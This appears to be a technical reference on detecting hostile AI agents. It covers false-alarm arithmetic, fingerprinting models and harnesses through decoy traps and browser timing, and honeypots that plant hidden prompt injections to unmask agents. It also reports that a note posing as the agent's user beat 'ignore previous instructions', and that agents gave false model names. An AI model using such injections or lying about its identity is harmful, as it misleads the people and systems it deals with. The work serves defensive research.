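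The number of separate decisions is therefore a better guide to workload than the number of alarms. For fixed jobs, the number of decisions depends mostly on how many templates are new or have changed. With AI agents, one correction is less likely to cover the next false alarm, because an agent such as a coding assistant may do something different in each session.

A false-positive rate has little meaning without its unit. For example, if errors are independent, a rate of 0.1% per command gives a benign session of 200 commands an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. Axelsson calls the choice of unit the "unit of analysis" problem, and he uses a group of ten audit records.

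### How much agent-likeness is worth

A defender might hope to remove many false alarms by asking whether the activity looks like an AI agent's. Suppose that 95% of hostile agents look agent-like, as does a fraction $f$ of benign sessions. The likelihood ratio of this evidence is

$$\frac{P(\text{agent-like}\mid H)}{P(\text{agent-like}\mid B)}=\frac{0.95}{f}$$

The last column below shows what happens if the company keeps only alarms from agent-like sessions, assuming its detector is no more likely to flag a benign agent than any other benign job.

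| Benign sessions that look agent-like ($f$) | Likelihood ratio | Added to the base-2 log-odds | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 9.9 | about 11 |
| 1% | 95 | 6.6 | about 110 |
| 5% | 19 | 4.2 | about 530 |
| 20% | 4.75 | 2.2 | about 2,100 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 0.9 | about 5,300 |

When legitimate agents are rare, agent-likeness is about as informative as the detector itself. When their share is 20%, agent-likeness provides little information, even if hostile agents behave exactly as before. Filtering alarms by agent-likeness would also discard every alarm about a human intruder.

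The assumption about the detector is generous. The likelihood ratio depends on how often the *false alarms* look agent-like, and agents may cause more than their share of them. If agents make up 5% of benign sessions but 40% of the false alarms, the ratio is 0.95/0.4, or about 2.4, instead of 19. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. In customers' telemetry from June 2026, rules that once fired almost only on malicious activity were also firing on harmless coding agents, though Sophos says the shift is "not large yet". Sophos also says that switching to another method after a failure, which used to separate a live attacker from a simple script, is now routine for benign agents.

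No public dataset gives $f$ for company networks, but data from software projects suggest that it is rising. *Agentic Very Much!* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found traces of coding agents in 72% of about 12,800 GitHub projects created after August 2025, against 26% of about 128,000 older projects. An earlier analysis of the older group, *Agentic Much?* (2026), had estimated 22% to 29%. These figures count projects that have used an agent at least once, so they cannot be used as estimates of $f$, which counts sessions. A disproportionate share of the new projects are also AI tools, whose developers are especially likely to use agents.

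The value of $f$ may also be high on developers' laptops and near zero on a database server, so a defender should estimate it for each peer group. These estimates are needed even with accurate fingerprinting, because a company's own agents may use the same models as attackers. Pasquini and colleagues could tell 15 models apart with about 90% accuracy, but they were separating attackers from one another.

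### Many attempts give many chances of detection

So far, the detector has had one chance per session, but an intruder often needs many attempts. If a defender has a 10% chance of noticing each one, and the chances are independent, the probability of noticing at least one of twenty is

$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.88$$

Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, uses this kind of arithmetic to examine how well a target is protected against very large numbers of AI attackers. Worms and botnets already attack at scale, but they repeat the same attack, so a defence that stops one attempt usually stops them all. Lohn considers what happens if AI makes each attempt different.

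In his simplest model, the target has $n$ defences, each of which fails against an attempt with probability $p$. The probability that at least one of $N$ independent attempts gets through all of them is

$$L=1-(1-p^n)^N$$

If a target has ten defences that each fail 43% of the time, five attempts have about a 0.1% chance of producing a breach. Each additional defence with the same failure rate lets the target face 2.3 times as many attempts at the same risk. Adding seventeen is enough to keep the risk from rising when attempts increase a millionfold. Lohn's main conclusion is that a small, linear increase in defences can offset an exponential increase in attacks.

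Another version assumes that each defence only delays the attacker. If the defender discovers intruders at rate $\lambda$ and each defence takes time $\tau$ to overcome, an attacker gets past all $n$ defences undetected with probability $e^{-\lambda\tau n}$. Speeding up attack and defence by the same factor leaves this probability unchanged, though it allows more attacks in the same period. If only the attacker speeds up, the probability rises sharply. With 20 defences and $\lambda\tau=1$, doubling the attacker's speed raises it from about two in a billion to about one in 22,000.

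Lohn's third model lets attackers learn. Once an attacker has broken a defence, it stays broken for that attacker, but every attempt carries a probability $d$ of detection. After a detection, the defender repairs everything. Attackers do not share what they learn, because Lohn expects them to fear that defenders would listen in. He gives the probability of at least one undetected breach by $N_A$ attackers as

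$$L=1-\left(1-(1-d)^{\,n(1-p)/p}\right)^{N_A}$$

In his example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defences. Each defence takes an average of 20 attempts to break ($p$ = 5%), and the defender detects 5% of attempts. The formula gives a breach probability of just under 5%. Doubling the number of defences, the attempts needed or the detection rate reduces it to about one in 100 million.

These figures are too optimistic, because the formula gives every attacker the average number of attempts. Some attackers will get lucky and break through quickly, and they are the most likely to escape detection. In the example, an attempt is as likely to break the current defence as to expose the attacker, so an attacker has a roughly even chance of getting past each defence and a one in 33,000 chance of getting past all 15. About three of the 100,000 attackers would therefore succeed. A calculation with the full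 distribution of attempts gives between two and five, depending on whether the defender can also detect the attempt that breaks a defence. The probability of at least one breach is then 87% to 99%, and it would take about 22 defences to bring it below 5%. Lohn's main conclusion still holds, since the risk falls exponentially with the number of defences, but the margin of safety is much smaller than his example suggests.

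Independence matters even more. In the example of twenty attempts, each with a 10% chance of detection, the defender has an 88% chance of noticing the attacker if the attempts are independent. If half of all attackers use a method the sensor cannot detect, and the defender notices 20% of the others' attempts, the average is still 10%, but the chance of noticing an attacker within twenty attempts falls to 49%. If all twenty attempts are the same command, which the detector either matches or doesn't, the chance is only 10%.

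Defences can also fail together. Fifteen detection rules that read the same endpoint sensor all fail if an attacker switches it off. With 100,000 attackers, the chance of such a shared failure must be less than one in two million per attacker to keep the breach probability below 5%. Agents run by a single operator also have little reason to withhold discoveries from each other, so the assumption that attackers do not share looks weakest for the kind of attack Lohn has in mind. He also ignores that repairs made after one detection can stop other attackers, which would make a breach less likely.

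False alarms also make repeated attempts less likely to expose an attacker, because an alarm that nobody investigates does not stop an intruder. Axelsson cites research on operators of industrial plants to argue that people lose faith in a warning system when half its alarms are false. If each attempt has a 10% chance of raising an alarm and analysts investigate only one alarm in ten, the chance of detection per attempt is 1%, and twenty attempts have only an 18% chance of exposing the attacker.

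Repeated attempts help detection most when the score requires several separate flags. Suppose each session has twenty actions, and a rule flags 10% of hostile actions and 0.1% of benign ones. Alerting on a single flag catches 88% of hostile sessions but produces about 225,000 false alarms for each true one at the company's base rate. Requiring three flags catches only 32% of hostile sessions but reduces false alarms to about 35 for each true one. This improvement depends on the flags being independent, so retries of one blocked action should not count as separate flags.

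### Why test results do not predict precision

Researchers often test a detector on data that contain far more attacks than an ordinary network does. The table shows how the company's detector scores on several common measures, first on a test set that is half hostile and then at a base rate of one in ten million.

| Measure | Balanced test set | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 99% | 99% |
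| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Precision | 99.9% | 0.01% |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Intrusion detection capability | 0.95 | 0.40 |

Accuracy is useless here, since a program that never raises an alarm would be right 99.99999% of the time. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely alarms and attacks coincide, falls along with precision. Intrusion detection capability, described in *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016), is the fraction by which a detector's output reduces uncertainty about whether activity is hostile. It takes the base rate into account, but a reader could not easily tell from a value of 0.40 that an analyst would face 10,000 false alarms for each true one.

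Many papers instead report the area under the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The area is the probability that a random hostile case scores higher than a random benign one, so it does not depend on the base rate. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) shows a detector whose ROC curve looks excellent on data with one attack per 100 benign cases, although its precision is too low for many security uses. The low precision is visible in a plot of precision against detection rate.

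But precision measured on a test set applies only at that set's base rate. In one dataset used in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, 2.09% of the scored processes belong to attacks. A precision of 90% on that dataset corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 420. If one case in ten million were hostile, the same detector would raise about 24,000 false alarms for each true one.

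The counting rules can matter as much as the base rate. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) examines ThreaTrace, which flags suspicious nodes in a provenance graph. ThreaTrace's reported precision was 0.938, yet only seven of its 994 alarms fell on nodes labelled as part of the attack. The scoring method counted every labelled node within two links of an alarm as a detection, which turned 994 alarms into 12,847 detections. It also ignored false alarms within two links of a labelled node. The labels also differ widely. Switching from ThreaTrace's labels to a much shorter list reduced the precision of another detector, MAGIC, from 0.944 to below 0.001, even though its alarms were unchanged.

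A small test cannot establish a very low false-positive rate. If a detector raises no false alarms on 1,000 benign sessions, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in ten million would take about 30 million benign sessions without a false alarm, or 300 days of the company's jobs. Too little benign data also makes it hard to set a threshold that keeps false alarms rare. Moon and colleagues point out that if the threshold is the highest score among $N$ benign validation cases, a new benign case from the same distribution exceeds it with probability $1/(N+1)$. When they reduced the validation data for one detector, its median number of false positives rose from 2 to 464, although the model and its test scores stayed the same.

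More useful measures are based on the number of alerts analysts can investigate. If they can investigate 20 a day, a test should report how many of those 20 are true, what share of attacks they include and how long each attack ran before its first alert. The test has to process events in order, because a ranking made at the end of the month uses scores that analysts would not have had on the first day. It should also report false alarms per machine per day on ordinary activity, with the threshold fixed beforehand. Defenders can measure that rate on their own network without waiting for an attack, as long as they investigate enough of the alarms to know which are false.

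## Laboratory tests of what sets agents apart from people and scripts

Before measuring agent-likeness, a defender has to decide which features to look for. The table lists candidates. Most follow from how agents work, and researchers have measured only some of them.

| Feature | Person | Script | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between commands | Seconds to minutes, with long breaks | Milliseconds, or a fixed delay | Usually seconds |
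| Variation in that time | Large | Small | Moderate |
| Response to a failure | Tries something else, slowly | Stops, repeats or follows a written branch | Tries something else within seconds |
| Parallel actions | Rare | The same ones in every run | Bursts of different commands, new each time |
| Command style | Short commands, typing mistakes | The same text in every run | Several commands on one line, new text in each session |
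| Free text | Brief and uneven | Fixed templates | Fluent, with the model's own habits |
| Traces of the harness | None | None | Recurring time limits, simultaneous tool calls, masked secrets |
| Connections to a model service | Only when using a chatbot | None | Before each step, if the harness runs on a monitored machine |

### Where the differences come from

An agent pauses between commands because the model has to write a reply before the harness can start the next one. At 50 tokens (pieces of words) a second, a 100-token reply makes the pause at least two seconds. The pauses vary more than a script's because replies differ in length, but they rarely include the minutes a person might spend reading or talking to a colleague. Defenders should measure from the end of one command to the start of the next, so that a slow command's running time isn't counted as thinking time. LimaCharlie,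 a security vendor, places agents between people and scripts, with bursts at machine speed and irregular pauses, but this is a description rather than a measurement.

A model can read an error message and choose a different tool, path or account, whereas a script can react only in ways its author wrote down. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which agents had to move between machines on a Windows test network, in two attack scenarios of nine and ten steps. The agents failed often, largely because of badly formed commands, an unstable environment, and mistakes in handling credentials or tracking what they had already done. A series of failed commands followed by variants may therefore be a clue that an agent is at work, but the study did not compare the agents with people or scripts. Such a series would not point to an attacker either, since Sophos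 observed that harmless coding agents also change method when security software blocks them.

Whether an agent runs commands in parallel depends on both the model and the harness. A model can output several commands in one step, and some harnesses run them all at once. When different commands start at the same instant, a person is probably not typing them, but a script could be running them.

Agents combine commands partly because each separate step requires another call to the model. Running `id; hostname; ls -la /opt 2>/dev/null | head -40` takes one call instead of three, and `head` keeps the output short enough for the model to read. Experienced administrators write such lines too. Typing mistakes are better evidence of a person. In *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) mentions seeing frustrated attackers work by hand and make typos.

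A model tends to use the same words and organise text the same way each time, so free text such as commit messages, support tickets and code comments can identify the model that wrote it.

The harness is easy to see if it runs on the monitored machine, because it is the parent process of the agent's commands and may set environment variables that contain its name. If it runs elsewhere, it leaves only indirect traces, such as a connection that always closes after the same number of seconds. Connections to a model service are visible only on the network where the harness runs. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) shows that agents built for particular tasks produce recognisable patterns even in encrypted traffic.

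None of these features reliably separates agents from both people and scripts. Tempo mainly helps distinguish agents from people, and a change of method mainly helps distinguish them from scripts, so a defender has to combine features. Mixed cases will still cause errors. For example, a person who pastes commands from a chatbot has an agent's command style but a person's tempo.

### Identifying the model behind an attack

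*Say Shibboleth* is the most detailed test on hostile agents. Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services that offer something an attacker wants, such as a deployment key, but first require input that can reveal what kind of attacker is responding. They call these services shibboleth traps, after the biblical story in which people gave away their origin by how they pronounced "shibboleth".

Three of the four traps request the model's name as if this were a routine part of connecting. One of them imitates a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. It doesn't open a session until the agent supplies a name in the right format, and it rejects placeholders and the names of retired models. Agents often give a false name first. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the names of six retired models before its own. Pasquini and colleagues therefore accept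 the first valid name that is not on a list of common false ones. This rule identified the right model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% when they used the first name the agent gave.

Openly requesting the true name, in what looked like an ordinary protocol requirement, also worked much better than planting a hidden instruction to report it. In a separate comparison on five models, the open request obtained the name in 14 of 15 runs, while the hidden instruction obtained it in none of 30. The agents identified the hidden instruction as an attempt to manipulate them.

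Two of the traps also require the agent to write text. In the MCP trap, it must write a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change. In the second, which uses A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, it must write an implementation plan and several messages. The classifier breaks this text into sequences of two to five characters, gives more weight to the unusual ones, and finds the known model whose average pattern is most similar. The defender can add a new model with a few sample runs, without retraining the classifier.

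Pasquini and colleagues tested 15 models. They ran 14 of them in three popular harnesses (Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and OpenCode) and Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. Each combination of model and harness made six attacks on a trap. Each attack had a task chosen at random from seven, including collecting credentials and getting in unnoticed. The table shows how often the method identified the right model.

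| Evidence | MCP trap | A2A trap |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name only | 88% | 90% |
| Behaviour (written text) only | 45% | 54% |
| Behaviour only, harness absent from training | 41% | 51% |
| Behaviour only, task absent from training | 36% | 54% |
| Declared name and behaviour combined | 90–91% | 92% |

The combined method uses the declared name if it is valid and the text otherwise. Its accuracy of 90% to 92% therefore mostly reflects how often agents answer truthfully, and the text adds only two or three percentage points. When Pasquini and colleagues told agents to conceal their identity, the declared names became useless, but the behavioural evidence still largely worked.

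An accuracy of 45% or 54% from text alone is still much better than guessing among 15 models, which would be right about 7% of the time. The right model was among the three best matches in 67% of runs on the MCP trap and 78% on the A2A trap. Results ranged from 81% for Grok 4.6 to 21% for GLM-5.3.

These figures probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. Pasquini and colleagues refined the traps using simulated attacks by five of the same 15 models, chosen because they were the hardest to tell apart. More importantly, an ordinary server doesn't prompt intruders for a risk assessment. A third trap records shell commands, which are much closer to normal execution telemetry, but the researchers have not yet tried to identify models from those commands.

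Trace, a system by Ediga and Chattopadhyay (2026), does use shell commands. According to Pasquini and colleagues, it identifies the correct model family in 98% of sessions on a honeypot. It chooses among seven families, each represented by one model, and all sessions come from a single scenario resembling a hacking competition. A classifier trained and tested on one puzzle may learn how each model solves that puzzle, which would be of little use against an attack on a company's database. The 98% also can't be compared directly with the 45% to 54% above, because Trace was tested with half as many candidates and no variation in the task.

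*AgentTrace* (2026) identifies the model behind an agent from the way it repairs errors. The test agents use tools that accept input only in a strict format, including a file-system interface and a program that runs Python. The experimenters tell an agent to copy ambiguous strings into a tool call and observe how it repairs the failures that follow. A defender could use this method on an agent that takes the defender's instructions, for example to check which model a supplier is really using, but not on an intruder's agent.

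### Identifying the harness

The fourth trap in *Say Shibboleth* identifies the harness without asking for any names. It imitates a system that installs software updates on many machines, and it gives three kinds of evidence:

- **Masked secrets.** The system's log contains three passwords or access tokens. Some harnesses hide part of a secret before the model reads it. Hermes Agent masks both tokens, OpenClaw masks one token and the password, and OpenCode and Claude Code mask nothing. The trap records which secret the agent later uses and whether it is complete.
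- **Time limits.** The trap holds one request open for 150 seconds. Some harnesses end the waiting command after a fixed time, while others leave it running and let the model continue.
- **Simultaneous tool calls.** The agent has to check several machines, and each check takes a second or two. Overlapping checks suggest that the harness runs tool calls at the same time.

Pasquini and colleagues wrote their rules before the test, from the source code and default settings of about twenty harnesses. In 92% of runs, the rules correctly identified which of four harnesses was running. The reported percentages correspond to 66 of 72 runs, so the test was small. In 44% of runs, the identification rested on evidence that only the harness could have produced, and it was always correct. In another 47%, it was correct but rested on weaker evidence, which the model could have produced by itself. For instance,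 a model that writes one tool call per step makes a parallel harness look sequential. Half of the six errors came from sessions of only four to six requests, which provided too little evidence.

Claude Opus 5 was the only model run in Claude Code and ran in no other harness, so the test cannot separate the model's influence from the harness's.

A harness is also poor evidence of hostility. Pasquini and colleagues chose widely used, general-purpose harnesses, and a developer who uses OpenCode for ordinary work would leave the same time limits behind. The result is more useful for enforcing policy. If a company allows only Claude Code, signs of another harness on a server suggest an unapproved agent, though they would not reveal that someone had taken over an approved one.

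### Agents and people in a web browser

Researchers have tested timing most thoroughly in web browsers. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models look up information on Wikipedia and search for products on Amazon. A small program in the page recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses and the time between them. In the main experiment, all 14 models used the same harness, so differences in their behaviour came from the models and the servers that ran them.

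The classifier reached an average F1 score of 73% to 79%, depending on the task. F1 combines precision with the detection rate, and guessing would give about 7%. The often-quoted 96% is the score for the most recognisable model. The strongest features were the variation in the time between actions, the average time between clicks, and the delay before the first action.

Random delays between actions lowered the accuracy of a classifier that had not been trained on them. After retraining on delayed sessions, the classifier recovered most of its accuracy, partly by giving more weight to where the agent clicked and which keys it used. So timing was the easiest evidence to use in this experiment, but other evidence was useful too.

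The classifier needed many events to score well. Its average score was 27% after ten events, 56% after fifty and 72% after a hundred. An intruder who runs four commands on a server, as in the first example in this reference, would leave the classifier much less data.

*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) reverses the design. It gives three open-source web agents the same model, so that any differences among them come from the agent software, and also compares them with commercial agents. It collects evidence from the encrypted connection, the web requests and the actions on the page. It tells one agent from another, as does the experiment by Lugoloobi and colleagues, who assume that the website has already identified the visitor as an agent.

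*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven browsing agents with 56 students, who all booked a flight, shopped and wrote in a forum on a website built for the study. It recorded 1,000 sessions for each agent and 546 for the students. Technical details of the browser, such as its plugins and screen size, did little to separate agents that used the same kind of browser. Behaviour was more informative. Some agents pasted text that a person would type, repeatedly deleted and retyped text, or jumped straight to a button without moving the pointer across the page.

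Wang and colleagues' system detected all seven agents, while a commercial product from Cloudflare detected only one. But their system was trained on examples of all seven, so the comparison does not show that it would detect an agent missing from its training data. Its precision would also be much lower on an ordinary website, since 93% of the sessions in the study came from agents.

Akamai, which delivers and protects websites, tried to recognise agents from only a few mouse movements. Its researchers used a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, and treated mouse events like words in a sentence. Agents produced short, direct sequences in which the pointer appeared, moved to its target and clicked, while people's pointers wandered and backtracked. Agents also often paused for two to three seconds between actions, which Akamai attributes to the model's processing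 time.

Most of the people whom Akamai's model mistook for agents had opened a page, clicked one link and left. Akamai calls them "genuine edge cases" and expects more timing information to help. But such visits are common on many websites, so even a small error rate among them could produce many false alarms. Servers have similar cases, such as an administrator who logs in, runs one prepared command and logs out.

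Only some of these results are likely to carry over to execution telemetry, because a server's log doesn't include mouse movements. The log does show pauses between actions and responses to errors, but none of the browser tests measured those on a command line.

### Decoys and the willingness to take bait

Decoys test what an attacker chooses to touch. *Hacking the Hackers*, a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, summarises one such study, *Honeyquest for LLMs* by Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026). The researchers showed 21 models 174 pieces of information that an attacker might find, such as file listings and web server replies. Some items were harmless, some were real weaknesses and some were bait, such as a planted `passwords.txt`. The models marked what they would attack. They made 10,962 decisions in total, which works out to three per model for each item.

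The models attacked the bait 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human red-teamers (security professionals who attack systems with permission). Suspecting a trap made little difference, as models still attacked in 73% of the cases where they wrote that something might be one.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The human results come from an earlier study by Kahlhofer and colleagues, not from a group tested alongside the models. Marking an item on a list also carries no risk, whereas a real attacker who touches a decoy may lose access to the network.

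The models also marked more of the real weaknesses for attack than people did, 77.6% compared with 44%. The models' share was almost the same as their share for bait, so much of the difference in the bait results may reflect a general readiness to mark items rather than a particular susceptibility to bait.

Even if the results are accurate, falling for a decoy is weak evidence that an attacker is an agent. The likelihood ratio is 78.5/37, or about 2.1, which adds 1.1 to the base-2 log-odds. Falling for a decoy can be much stronger evidence that the activity is hostile, because ordinary users have no reason to use a planted password. Horizon3.ai similarly recommends using decoys to raise alarms. In its results, decoys reduced people's attacks on real weaknesses by 22% but had no statistically significant effect on the models.

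How strongly a triggered decoy indicates an attack depends on how often legitimate agents trigger it too. A coding assistant searching a project for its settings might open `passwords.txt` with no instruction to steal anything. The study had no group of legitimate agents for comparison. A decoy that requires a further deliberate step, such as logging in with the planted password, should cause fewer false alarms than one triggered by opening the file.

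### What the experiments leave untested

The next table shows what each study compares. One of them, *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026), looked for differences between coding agents in 33,580 pull requests (proposed changes to a software project).

| Study | What it tells apart | Kind of activity |
|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | 15 models; 4 harnesses | Attacks only |
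| Trace | 7 model families | Attacks only |
| *AgentTrace* | Models | Test tasks |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 14 models | Harmless browsing |
| *Whose Agent Are You?* | Web agents | Harmless browsing |
| Ghaleb | Coding agents | Software development |
| Wang and colleagues | 7 agents and people | Harmless browsing |
| Akamai | Agents and people | Web visits |
| *Hacking the Hackers* | Attack choices of 21 models and people | Simulated attack decisions |

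Most of these studies distinguish one agent from another. Only three compare agents with people, and none compares agents with the deployment scripts and scheduled jobs that account for much of the activity on a company's servers. High accuracy at distinguishing agents from each other therefore can't be used to estimate $f$, the share of benign sessions that look agent-like.

None of the studies in the table separates hostile agents from legitimate ones on the same machines. The closest is still Zheng and colleagues' test of AgentSight on a single staged takeover of a coding agent.

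A fair test would use the same models and harnesses for attacks and ordinary work, and would give them overlapping tasks, such as stealing a service's credentials in the attack and moving that service in the ordinary work. If the attacks all came from DeepSeek models in Hermes Agent and the ordinary work from Claude in Claude Code, a classifier could separate the two sets almost perfectly by recognising the products, and it would then miss an attacker who used Claude Code. People and scripts should do the same legitimate work as the agents, so that the researcher can measure how often each benign group crosses a fixed threshold.

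### How long a signature lasts

Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect the signatures of hostile agents to be "harder to establish and shorter-lived" than those of conventional attacks. They argue that an agent can vary its methods at each step. If it also writes new code for each target, it may not repeat a pattern often enough for defenders to learn it. A pattern they do learn may disappear when the attacker changes the model, the harness or the tools.

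PROMPTFLUX, malware that Google documented in 2025, contains a prompt that asks Google's Gemini model to rewrite the malware's entire source code every hour. This would defeat a rule that looks for a particular file, but not necessarily a behavioural rule, because the program still has to contact the model and replace its own code, and both actions can appear in telemetry.

The early research that Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite for the opposing view, Ghaleb's work and the study of encrypted traffic, does not deal with attacks. The tests on unfamiliar harnesses and tasks are more direct evidence because they measure what happens when one part of the agent changes.

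| Change between training and testing | Browser actions and timing (Lugoloobi and colleagues, F1) | Written text (Pasquini and colleagues, accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73–79% | 45% and 54% |
| New task | 41–56% | 36% and 54% |
| New website | 26–30% | Not tested |
| New harness | 10–21% | 41% and 51% |

The harness result in the browser column comes from a smaller test with six models, where guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The browser classifier scored 80% to 83% when the harness stayed the same, but did no better than guessing when it changed. The text classifier lost only three or four percentage points when the harness changed.

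The likely reason is that the harness determines which browser actions are available and affects how long each one takes, but has much less influence on how the model words a paragraph. A signature should last as long as the part of the agent that produces it, so timing may become useless when the harness changes, while writing style may remain useful until the attacker changes the model. This supports Mittelsteadt and colleagues' prediction for timing but suggests that it is too general.

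Recognizing a new model is harder than identifying a known one. Lugoloobi and colleagues left one model at a time out of the training data and tested whether the classifier could detect that its sessions came from an unfamiliar model. For most models, it did only slightly better than chance. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when the classifier had been trained on it, but when it was left out, the classifier did worse than chance on three of the four tasks.

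This matters less if a defender can learn a new signature quickly and from little data. Lugoloobi and colleagues needed about a third of their training sessions to come close to the best accuracy, and retraining took about three seconds. When they trained on sessions from both harnesses, the score recovered to between 74% and 81%. These results count against the claim that signatures will be hard to establish, at least for models and harnesses that a defender can obtain and run. An attacker's private harness is different because the defender may see it only once, for only a few commands.

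The experiments also use only one model per session. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point to attacks that have already combined several, using a cheaper model to explore the target and a more capable one to break in. A defender facing such an attack would see a mixture of signatures, and a classifier that expects one model per session could give a wrong answer with high confidence.

For risk scoring, how long the general signs of an agent last matters more than how long a defender can recognise a particular model. Fixed time limits are likely to become outdated. As models and servers get faster, the pauses of two to three seconds that Akamai observed should shrink, and so might the pauses behind the timing rule that one honeypot project adopted in 2024. A more lasting sign should be that each command depends on the previous output, because an agent that ignored the results of its actions would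 be no better than a script.

None of these experiments measures that dependence or tracks a signature over months. A researcher could do so by training a detector on this year's agents and testing it, with the same threshold, on next year's. Until someone does, a defender who uses agent-likeness should retest the rule after each major release of the models and harnesses it is meant to recognise.

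## What honeypots have recorded in the wild

A honeypot is a decoy system set up to record attackers. The idea goes back at least to 1986, when Clifford Stoll used bait at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory to track a West German hacker. Because a honeypot has no legitimate users, Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect its alerts to contain almost no false positives.

This reverses the base-rate problem. For the company with one hostile session in ten million, the base-2 log-odds of an attack started at about −23.3. If 99 of every 100 visits to a honeypot are hostile, they start at about +6.6, before an analyst has looked at any commands. Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of honeypots and language models, that defenders using honeypots don't have to search for malicious activity in a mass of benign logs. The defender mainly has to work out whether the attacker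 is a person, a script or an agent.

A visit to a honeypot is strong evidence of hostility but not proof, because a decoy that offers something useful can attract legitimate agents. SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap* describes a honeypot that imitated an open server for language models. Someone added it to a service offering "free" models, and a genuine coding agent then sent it a session history, file listings and a list of the agent's tools. The agent's user had probably done nothing wrong.

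### Palisade's trap for language models

Palisade Research, an AI safety research group, was the first to measure AI agents among ordinary internet attackers. For *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) modified Cowrie, an open-source program that imitates a server reachable by SSH, the usual protocol for remote login. They ran it on ten network addresses in several countries, pointed sensitive-looking domain names at it, and made sure it appeared on Shodan and Censys, two search engines for exposed machines.

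To separate agents from scripts, the honeypot hides instructions in its login message, some files and the output of common commands. The output of `uname`, which normally names the operating system, also mentions a secret command that requires the name of the first US president. A script ignores this text, but a language model can work out the answer and run `cat8193 /Washington`. The honeypot then displays a request for a poem about the visitor's original purpose, which might reveal what the operator told the agent to do.

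Reworr and Volkov chose the wording by testing it on an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. A note presented as an important message from the agent's user worked better than a direct order to ignore previous instructions. The note worked less well when it requested the agent's own instructions, so the honeypot first requests that the agent run a harmless command.

A person could also read the hidden text and follow its instructions. To rule this out, Reworr and Volkov measured response times. Their test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while human testers needed several seconds to read, think and type. Speed alone doesn't distinguish agents from ordinary bots, most of which also responded in under 1.7 seconds. Palisade therefore calls a session a "potential" agent if it follows the hidden instruction, and a "confirmed" agent if it also responds quickly.

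One session followed the instruction with a median response time of 1.7 seconds, though the honeypot failed to extract the session operator's own instructions. Another also complied but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought a person was probably behind it.

### Fourteen sessions in 21 million attempts

The honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential agents in about three months. Later counts come from the dashboard on Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* website, from Dropzone AI, a security vendor that relayed Palisade's figures, and from Mittelsteadt and colleagues.

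| Count as of | Attempts | Potential agents | Confirmed agents | Potential agents per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 8.1 million | 8 | Not given | 1.0 |
| August 2025 | 12.4 million | 9 | 3 | 0.7 |
| December 2025 | 16.6 million | 14 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Early 2026 | Over 21 million | 14 | 3 | 0.7 |

The count of 14 potential agents is a count of sessions, so there may be far fewer attackers. According to the dashboard, the sessions came from only seven network addresses. Three addresses account for ten of the sessions, and two of those three are almost identical, which suggests a single operator. The three confirmed agents each came from a different address that appears only once.

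The number of attempts is just as hard to interpret. A single address made more than 156,000 of them, so a percentage of attempts cannot be read as a percentage of attackers.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues take the low numbers to mean that autonomous hacking agents exist but are not yet a significant force. This conclusion is fairly safe for bulk attacks on SSH servers up to early 2026. Even if the honeypot missed 99 of every 100 agents, there would have been about 1,400 agent sessions in 21 million attempts, or one in 15,000.

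The lack of new detections after December 2025 is much weaker evidence that agents stayed rare, because the test may have stopped working. Pasquini and colleagues note that developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist hidden instructions, and such instructions also failed in their comparison. Palisade counts an agent that ignores the hidden instructions as an ordinary bot.

### Why a fixed time limit goes out of date

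The 1.7-second limit comes from agents built on one model from 2024. Palisade Research's *LLM Honeypot Explainer* reports that most agents average less than 1.5 seconds per command.

Many newer agents are slower because the model reasons in writing before it acts. At 50 tokens a second, 500 tokens of reasoning take ten seconds. Even the browser agents that Akamai observed often paused for two to three seconds. Such a slow agent could follow the hidden instruction and still fail the timing test.

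The session with ten-second pauses could therefore have been an agent, and a similar session today would be even harder to attribute to a person. The same doubt applies to the 11 potential agents that Palisade never confirmed.

Raising the limit to ten seconds would catch more agents, but it would also misclassify people who type a short answer quickly. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that operators can also slow their agents down on purpose. An operator who attacks many machines in parallel would lose little by doing so.

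The likelihood ratio shows how the value of the timing test changes as agents slow down. Suppose 1% of the people who follow the hidden instruction respond within 1.7 seconds. The table shows how much a quick or slow response adds to the base-2 log-odds that the visitor is an agent rather than a person. The percentages are invented.

| Agents that respond within 1.7 seconds | Quick response adds | Slow response adds |
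|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6.6 | −4.3 |
| 30% | 4.9 | −0.5 |
| 5% | 2.3 | −0.1 |

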